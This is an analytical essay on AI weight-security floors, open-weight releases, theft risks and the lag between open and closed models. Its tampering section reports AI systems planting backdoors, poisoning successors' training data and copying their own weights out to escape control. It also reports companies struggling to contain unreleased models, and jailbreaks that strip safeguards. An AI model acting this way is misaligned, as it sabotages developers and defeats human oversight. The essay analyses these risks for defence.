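# Open-weight releases, non-signatory developers and the value of shared AI security floors

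## Security floors, open weights and the case that one defeats the other

An AI security floor is a minimum level of protection that several AI developers (the signatories) agree to give their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and guard them against theft. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. If the published models are about as capable as the guarded ones, it is fair to ask what the guarding achieves. The same doubt arises when an outsider, meaning a developer that hasn't agreed to the floor, keeps a comparable model secret but protects it badly.

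### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights. It focuses on weights because they contain the result of training, so a thief who steals them can skip that process. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of data, specialised research and computing, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.

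A stolen copy also lacks most of the developer's safeguards, because most of them are not in the weights. When someone uses a model through the developer's service, the company can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse and close the account. The stolen file includes none of these controls. It does include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but a holder of the weights can remove much of that by training the model a little further. Magic, a company that builds coding models, says in its safety policy that its safeguards are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession" (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A developer also cannot recall a file once others have copied it. RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked beyond recall, and possibly a second; the press reports it cites concern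 a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

How exposed a model is to theft depends on how its developer has released it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service. Some closed models are also unreleased, so no outsider can use them, either because testing is still under way or because the company keeps them for its own work. The "frontier" is the highest capability that any model, released or not, has reached at a given date, so the public may never have seen the most capable model. The "public frontier" counts only models that outsiders can use.

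Open release lets researchers study a model's internals and lets firms run it on their own machines without sending private data elsewhere, and no supplier can withdraw it. But once the weights are public, RAND notes, securing particular copies has no value, so the security decision that matters is whether to publish them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND also supplied the scale that developers and policymakers now use to discuss weight protection. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strength of the attacker that a system at that level would probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

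| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
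| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 attacks differ mainly in how much priority the attacking state gives them, rather than in who attacks. States can mount SL4 attacks more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve SL5 attacks for a handful of targets on which they will spend whatever is needed. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 security, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres.

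The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed at a basic level about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. There is little public evidence about which levels companies have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, offered an informed guess that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

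### What the existing floors require

The nearest things to a shared floor today are two voluntary agreements and a collection of company policies.

The older agreement is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the following February. The signatories promise rather little on security. The text, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it, commits them to invest in cybersecurity and insider safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". It mentions no attackers other than insiders and sets no level of protection.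 Each company is to work out the details in its own safety framework. Because the clause covers only weights that a company has chosen not to release, a signatory can publish a model without breaching it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more exact. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Code's security commitment applies to the most advanced models, those that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Signatories must define a security goal that states which attackers their protections should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition). They must then maintain suitable protections until they delete or publish the weights. They also report to the EU's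 AI Office how far these protections match recognised guidance, and the Code's named example is RAND's study. The attackers they must cover are close to those of SL3, though the measure does not cite a RAND level. Models less capable than one that anyone can download are exempt.

In September 2026, the European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models were also missing from the list.

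Company frameworks contain most of the detail. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found twelve of them in December 2025, of which eleven dealt with weight security. All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so eight of the twenty signatories had yet to publish a policy that METR counted. Usually, when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company moves its weights to a higher security standard. A company may also do this before the tests are conclusive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes introducing a stricter standard with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company saw a growing risk that its coming models would reach the threshold. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Microsoft's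 framework likewise aims to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, for models it rates as high-risk. Google DeepMind at first recommended only SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Version 3.1 of its framework, which Google DeepMind (2025) dates to April 2026, raised that to "Security Level 2+". According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing.

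These documents come close to a common minimum of around SL3, which is meant to protect against criminals and insiders. Above that level, where security becomes burdensome, two of the leading developers have made their commitments depend on what others do. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR examined, recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt protection roughly in line with SL4 for models of that kind, and for models that could stand in for scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic declines to commit to this alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some promises make sense only if competitors match them.

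### The undercutting argument

An outside model undercuts a floor when it makes the floor less useful, by putting abilities like the protected ones within easier reach. In its plainest form, the case that open release defeats a security floor has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Protecting weights to a high standard is costly.
2. Models of comparable ability will soon be free to download.
3. An attacker who wants that ability will use the free copy and not trouble to steal a guarded one.
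4. Therefore protecting the weights buys little.

Nobody disputes that guarding a copy of a model is pointless once its developer has published it. The undercutting argument extends this point to cases where a different, similar model is expected to be published later. The argument's strength depends on how far the point still holds in those cases.

The cost of a security floor rises steeply with its level. RAND warns that SL4 requires significantly more sacrifice of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Experts disagree even about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some wanting the number in the low tens. Slower research may well matter more to a company than the money, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI companies are trying to raise protection without slowing development. But companies have commercial reasons to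 guard their weights anyway, and many already have much of SL1 and SL2 in place. The relevant figure is therefore how much more each signatory would spend than it would have without the floor.

The claim that comparable models will soon be free has two measurable parts. "Soon" refers to the lag between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it. "Comparable" depends on the ability, since an open-weight model might match a closed one at writing software but trail it at breaking into networks. The claim also depends on whether the comparison is with the best model on sale or an unreleased one, and whether developers who release weights today will keep doing so as their models grow more dangerous.

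Whether attackers would settle for an open-weight model depends on their aims and means. A criminal who needs a tool that works may be content with last year's capabilities. An intelligence service may want the best model available, or a rival's model specifically, to study or build on. The open-weight model must also be able to do what the attacker wants on hardware the attacker can get, with the dangerous knowledge still in it.

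Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on two more assumptions that people who make the argument tend to leave unstated. The first is that a floor is valuable only because it keeps an ability away from attackers, which could be false if theft does harm that publication does not. The second is that keeping the ability away for a few months is worth little, which depends on what defenders manage to do in that time.

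### Outsiders who keep their weights closed

A separate worry is that a non-signatory could train a model as good as the signatories' and keep it closed, but secure it only to SL1 or SL2. A thief would then have no reason to attack the best-defended company. RAND makes the same point about a single firm, where one forgotten and poorly protected copy can undo otherwise thorough security.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that five signatories each have a 2 per cent risk of having their weights stolen in a given year, and that one outsider with a comparable model has a 30 per cent risk. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of the six loses its weights is 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.70), or about 37 per cent. A stricter floor that halves each signatory's risk lowers this to about 33 per cent. Without the outsider, the same floor would lower the chance from 9.6 to 4.9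 per cent. The outsider accounts for most of the total risk, but it reduces the gain from the floor only from 4.7 to 3.3 percentage points. In general, the gain is multiplied by (1 − q), where q is the outsider's own risk of theft. If the outsider releases its weights openly, q is in effect 1 from the day of publication, and on this simple calculation the gain falls to zero.

The calculation treats every theft as equally bad, which is doubtful. Published weights reach everyone at once, and defenders know about it. Weights stolen from a careless developer outside the floor may reach only one intelligence service, and the victim may not find out for years. An outsider can also be the thief. Anthropic accounts for this in its recommendations for models that automate research. Security would have to withstand the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, but developers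 within such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. How much a closed outsider undercuts the floor therefore depends on how good its model is, how well it protects the weights and who would want to steal them. Its security is the hardest of these to assess, because a company that has not joined a floor has not promised to report on it.

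## Separate the harms of theft from the harms of open release

A free model a few months old would serve some thieves as well as a stolen one, but others would have no use for it. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguished between two threats in a way that helps to tell these thieves apart. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology firms had signed a letter defending open weights. Amodei opposed a ban and used the distinction to explain why.

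His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and will use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He calls it "irrelevant" whether that government's models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. His second worry is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thinks open release may well matter for these risks, because a developer loses control of a model's weights after publishing them.

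Amodei was writing about who builds and publishes models and mentioned theft only in passing, but the distinction also applies to theft. A government that wants to be ahead can't get a lead from a model that every other government can download, while a criminal doesn't need a lead and can use the open model. Open release therefore removes much of a criminal's reason to steal a model, but much less of a government's.

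Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei has a commercial stake in this debate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect that extra scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. The distinction between the harms of theft and the harms of open release holds whatever Amodei's motives, and half of it is a concession to the other side.

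### Misuse by individuals and criminals

Stealing weights from a company with even moderate security takes skills that most criminals lack, and they have easier ways to use a capable model. They can download one and remove its safeguards. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 study by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites an experiment in which researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, with no loss of performance. They can also abuse a closed model through the developer's service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes criminals and state-backed groups doing so with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026.

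Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025 to narrow the stricter security standard it was about to introduce with Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of its policy dropped two groups from the list of attackers the standard had to stop: employees who have or can request standing access to the systems that process the weights, and employees working under the influence of a foreign state, of whom the policy had previously excluded only the most sophisticated. The standard was meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, a danger that grows with the number of people who get such help without safeguards. Anthropic judged that a universal jailbreak, a technique that generally defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give many people this unsafeguarded help. The few employees able to steal the weights would not change the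 risk much.

A later incident, in which nobody took any weights, fits this reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

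The argument has a gap, though, because a developer can fix a jailbreak or cancel a key but can't recall a stolen copy, which the thief may publish. If that happened, one theft would produce the mass access that Anthropic had in mind, without the testing and filtering that a responsible developer might do before an open release. Narrowing the standard makes most sense if a thief is unlikely to publish the model, or if comparable free models already exist.

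Criminals sometimes can't download a model as capable as the one they might steal. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months. Until one did, securing the weights could help protect against ordinary crime as well as espionage.

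Theft and open release also differ in who else gets the model. NTIA notes that firms can adapt an open-weight model to detect attacks, and that outsiders can audit the developer's safety claims. Theft gives the public neither benefit. Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders overall, particularly in biology, where attackers might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to deliver. He may be right, but theft is still worse than release for the same number of attackers, because only release also helps defenders. Release usually reaches far more attackers, however, so neither is worse in every case.

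### What it takes to run 2.8 trillion parameters

Someone who has a model's weights still needs enough memory to run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced the Chinese company's K3 in July 2026 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for K3's successor, gives the same size. At two bytes per parameter, a common format in training, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot published K3 in a compressed form that still needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide by Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips.

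A home computer has far less memory than that. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, can hold the model with room to spare. The cloud company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users. K3's design reduces the amount of calculation, but not the memory needed. Most of the network consists of 896 "experts", of which only 16 work on any one token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

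*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes running K3 on less hardware, using two older server processors, a large amount of ordinary memory and some help from a graphics card. This would be slow. That type of memory delivers roughly 400 gigabytes a second, and every token requires reading some 50 gigabytes of active parameters, so without the graphics card the limit is about eight tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens would take about a day and a half. Hosted versions of K3 produce a million tokens for $15, according to Thunder Compute's listing.

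Companies will run the free model for customers, so a person who wants to use it doesn't need any hardware. A thief who gave a stolen model to one of these companies would risk exposure, so the thief has to buy or rent chips and keep quiet about what is on them. Closed developers don't publish the size of their best models, but a stolen one probably needs machines of at least this class. The need for computing power gives a small attacker another reason to prefer the free model. A hosting company can also refuse or report a suspicious customer, an opportunity defenders lose when an attacker runs a private copy.

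A shortage of chips limits any attack that depends on volume, but does little to stop someone from getting advice on growing a pathogen. That advice might take a few million tokens, at a cost of tens of dollars. A gang that wants to probe thousands of networks at once needs many copies of a model running in parallel, and a state that wants AI to do the work of thousands of researchers needs whole data centres.

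### States and rival developers

An intelligence agency can do a lot of routine work with a free model, such as translating intercepted messages or sorting them by topic, and no security floor can prevent this. But when two states compete directly and the result depends on who has the better model, the free model doesn't help the weaker side catch up, because the stronger side has both that model and a better one. If the weaker side steals a frontier model, it immediately has an equally good one, though it still needs enough chips to run as many copies.

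Amodei thinks that chips are China's main constraint, and that Chinese developers can partly make up for it by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In his account, distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, while theft could bring them level with it. If he is right, a state with strong developers would advance by those few months if it stole a frontier model. A state without strong developers would advance much further, but free models have already given it most of that improvement.

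Stolen weights have another intelligence use. If a government relies on a particular model, an adversary with a private copy can search it for inputs that make it fail, as often as it likes and without anyone noticing. Free models are a poor substitute, though they help a little because weaknesses carry over from one model to another. NTIA mentions a jailbreak for Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. But with an exact copy, the adversary can test an attack before using it.

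None of this was decisive for the models of early 2025. The security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to those programmes' ability to do harm. That reasoning no longer holds once a model is good enough to help an expert team.

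A rival developer might use the stolen model as a research assistant, train its own models on the output with no supplier to cut off its access, or continue training the stolen model itself. It can do the same with an open-weight model, usually with permission, so a developer well behind the frontier has little need to steal. A developer close to the frontier has more reason to, because open-weight models are no better than its own, but it would have to hide where its next product came from.

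The most serious use of a stolen model is probably AI research. Anthropic warns in its current policy that automated AI research could by itself speed up progress so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. A rival that stole a model capable of this research would gain that speed-up too.

### Models that nobody outside can use

The discussion so far has compared free models with the best ones on sale, but the model most worth stealing may be unreleased. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for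 more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Anthropic's August risk report had given a more modest picture. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it disclosed an internal model that the company used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release. Model 2's lead depends on the measure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put it at 1.5 points on a general index of capability, or about a month of normal progress, and suspected that this was too low. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, which a rival developer would care more about, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time, scored 50.3 per cent.

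A rival can't train on an unreleased model's outputs, so breaking in is the only way to get its abilities. Analysts who compare open-weight models only with public releases will underestimate what a thief could gain. They also can't confidently correct the estimate, because nobody outside the company has tested the model.

A stolen model in this state may be more dangerous than a stolen finished product. Mills's sources said that the companies had found their most advanced models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic told her. A thief would know less about such a model's faults than the company already struggling with it, and would probably be less cautious. Mills also reports that both companies are debating internally whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If they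 do stop, more of their models will have no public counterpart, and the case for guarding them will be stronger.

### Training methods

A stolen training method might be more valuable than a stolen model to a rival that has the chips to use it. The model starts to go out of date immediately, while the method can improve every model the rival trains from then on.

Open developers publish much of this knowledge. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), Moonshot's technical report on K3 contains a concrete, reusable recipe for training models of around three trillion parameters. The changes it describes made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient. Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips it used for the main training run, or how much text it trained on. A reader can learn a lot from the report, but not the closed companies' latest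 discoveries.

A security floor for weights does little to protect methods. Moving more than a terabyte of weights out of a building unnoticed is hard, and RAND's higher security levels use this by limiting how fast data can leave. But an important technique may fit on one page, or an employee who changes jobs may remember it. Staff vetting and isolated networks also protect methods to some extent. Signatories that want more protection have to extend the floor to code and research documents.

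### Tampering with weights

An attacker who reaches the weights might alter them instead of copying them. The attacker could add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that rarely appears. For example, the model could write a security flaw into any program it produces for one chosen customer and otherwise behave normally. A backdoor does harm because customers trust the developer's own model, and they would be just as exposed if an equally good model were free to download.

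Once a model's weights are published, there is no use in keeping copies secret, but the developer still has to make sure that people download the model it trained, since a backdoor inserted before release would reach everyone who uses it. This qualifies RAND's point that securing copies of published weights has no value.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed model integrity as an aim of its security standards, and required controls to ensure that only trusted code and hardware go into the systems that produce models. For models that automate research, Anthropic now recommends that developers guard against unauthorised changes by anyone, including insiders with the highest level of access and the chief executive.

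The insider threat might also come from the AI itself. For models able to replace a junior researcher, Anthropic's version 2.2 treated sabotage by the AI system inside the company as the main threat, and theft as largely irrelevant. thezvi lists several dangers from the August 2026 report, including models that plant backdoors in code, poison their successors' training data, or copy their own weights out of the company and run where nobody controls them. thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping in this way. Limits on outgoing data help prevent escape because they apply equally to people and programs. They do not prevent the poisoning of training data, since the poisoned data can be small and never has to leave the company, so a security floor concerned only with secrecy would miss this danger.

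The table compares what an attacker could use instead of theft or tampering with what a floor can still prevent.

| Harm | Substitute available to the attacker | What the floor still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse by many people | A free model, once one has the ability; jailbreaks and misused accounts before then | A theft that ends in publication before free models catch up |
| Cybercrime | Free models, hosted cheaply; closed services | Early access to hacking abilities that no free model has yet |
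| Military and intelligence use by a state | Good for routine work; no help in gaining a lead | A state drawing level with the best model by theft, or testing attacks on an exact copy |
| A rival building on the model | Older free models, published recipes, distillation | A rival near the frontier taking the newest model, above all one that automates research |
| Theft of an unreleased model | None until another developer catches up | Almost all of the harm, if the security holds |
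| Theft of training methods | Published technical reports, in part | Little, unless the floor also covers code, documents and staff |
| Tampering, or a model's own escape | None | Secret changes, if the floor includes integrity checks; escape, if it limits outgoing data |

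## Measure how many months public models trail closed ones

Several of the protections in the table above last only until a public model catches up with the closed ones, so their value depends on how long that takes. Estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to about ten months, and some of the widest disagreements are about a single model.

### How to calculate the lag

Take an open-weight model's score on some test, find the first closed model on public offer that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates. If the open model scores s, its weights come out on day D, and a closed model first reached s on day T(s), then

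lag at release = D − T(s)

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that score, had come out 64 days earlier, and that gap is K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

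On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but Fable 5.1 was now 93 days old, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with a score of 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. The lag on any day t is t − T(s), where s is the score of the best open-weight model available that day.

The current lag in months measures how out of date an attacker's free model is. The gap in points measures how much better the best closed model is, but only on one index, and points don't convert into months at a fixed rate.

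The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Using the October date would cut the lag to 52 days. For a security floor, the lag should be measured to 4 November, because Moonshot could filter requests and close accounts until then.

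The lag also depends on which open-weight models are counted. The best American one on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, with a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A company that refuses to use Chinese models is therefore about three months further behind than one that accepts them. An attacker has little reason to refuse them, so the shorter lag is the relevant one here.

### Why the lag grows and then drops

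Once an open-weight model is released, its score doesn't change, and neither does the date on which a closed model first reached that score. The lag therefore grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It then drops because the comparison moves to a more recent closed model, so a chart of the lag over time has a sawtooth shape.

A new closed model immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the lag in days. The gap in points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has swung widely. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the end of April. When Moonshot AI introduced K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis calculated that publishing the weights would cut the gap from 12 points to 3. Anyone who looked only in early November would have thought that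 open models had nearly caught up. By 4 December, however, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Scores on the Intelligence Index are also hard to compare over long periods, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions. The best open-weight models scored 54 in April and K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, but that one-point difference can't be a fair measure of half a year's progress. Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

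The saw-tooth pattern also makes the average lag over time higher than the typical lag at release. If each new open-weight leader arrives with a lag of L days and P days pass between leaders, the average lag is L + P/2. For example, a hypothetical lag of 60 days at release and 120 days between releases give an average of 120 days, twice the lag at release, which is the figure news coverage reports.

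### How long a closed model stays ahead

A developer deciding how well to guard a new model needs to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match it. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap. The lag at release, which is the time between an open-weight release and the first closed model that scored at least as high, tends to underestimate this gap. A strong open-weight release overtakes several closed models at once, and the weaker ones may have come out earlier and gone unmatched for longer.

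K3.1 Pro shows the difference. Its score was also higher than that of Claude Fable 5, which by Raschka's dates had been on sale for 148 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. So although the lag at release was about two months, Fable 5 may have gone unmatched for nearly five. (It was less if some other open-weight model passed Fable 5 in between.)

The forward-looking gap has to be forecast when no open model has yet matched the closed one. In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trends of Chinese and American models on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The Chinese trend reached the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's steeper trend reached it in under nine months. On the same index, the backward-looking lag of the best Chinese model was only about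 five months. These forecasts assume that the trends continue, and one unusually good release could upset them, but they suggest that the lag at release is a poor measure of how long a developer's secrets will keep it ahead.

### What the averages say

Epoch AI has published two averages of how many months open models trail closed ones, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The October 2025 average covers models since January 2023. Epoch gave it as three months, though the calculated value was 3.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for some weeks in the summer of 2024.

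Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from 3.5 months in its earlier estimate. The gap may not have widened, because the increase is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error and Epoch had changed its method. The earlier average compared the dates on which open and closed models reached each score, while the later one averaged the lag on each day of the period.

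Epoch uses a lenient test for whether an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. In the 2026 analysis, it repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on best estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margin of error on K2.6's score ran from about 148 to 159, which was wide enough for it to count as level with much newer models under the lenient test.

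Raschka's estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at release show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon Ergo 175. Ergo's lag is a poor measure of how far the public frontier trailed, because a better open-weight model was already available.

The lags are longer on tests that developers can't see. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in the first half of 2026 trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests. Each lag is the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model passing it, with scores usually set five percentage points apart. The exact figures are uncertain because the private tests were not perfectly private and some of the older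 scores came from developers. The difference between public and private tests is better supported, since a US government agency found something similar with one model.

### One model, several lags

That agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests both American and Chinese models. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as closed models two months older. CAISI had committed to its own benchmarks beforehand, and on these V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

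Kimi K3 caused an even wider disagreement in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the American lead had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated the lead at four months or more, with six as the best guess. scaling01 got different answers from two indices. On the Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days older. On Epoch's index, partial results placed it between two OpenAI models from February and March.

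When a public model's score falls between those of two closed models, the lag estimate has some additional error. Counting from the better closed model, as Raschka does, gives a shorter lag than counting from the worse one. The table also draws on yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies the lag formula to the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Yardstick | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
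| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

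For all three models, the Intelligence Index gives a much shorter lag than the broader yardsticks do.

### Training towards known tests

A developer that knows which tests matter can build practice tasks that resemble them, which raises its model's score more than its general ability. All developers have some reason to do this, but Lambert (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026) suspects that the leading Chinese ones focus on benchmarks slightly more because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models.

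CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this explanation. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. The results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), were similar. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

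These comparisons don't prove that the developers trained on the tests. PortBench may demand skills in which closed models have a real lead. Lambert thinks it would be naive to attribute the Chinese results to overfitting (training too closely to particular tests). He points out that open-weight models do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks. Either way, a thief or attacker cares about work that no benchmark covers exactly, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

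The gap is similar on a test that few developers would think of training for. In September 2026, Epoch reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on its own benchmark of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

### The choice of index

An index is a weighted collection of tests, and the weights can change how far open models appear to trail closed ones. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index. Open-weight models are strong in both areas, and scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. Someone worried about automated programming might reasonably prefer the index because it gives these tasks so much weight.

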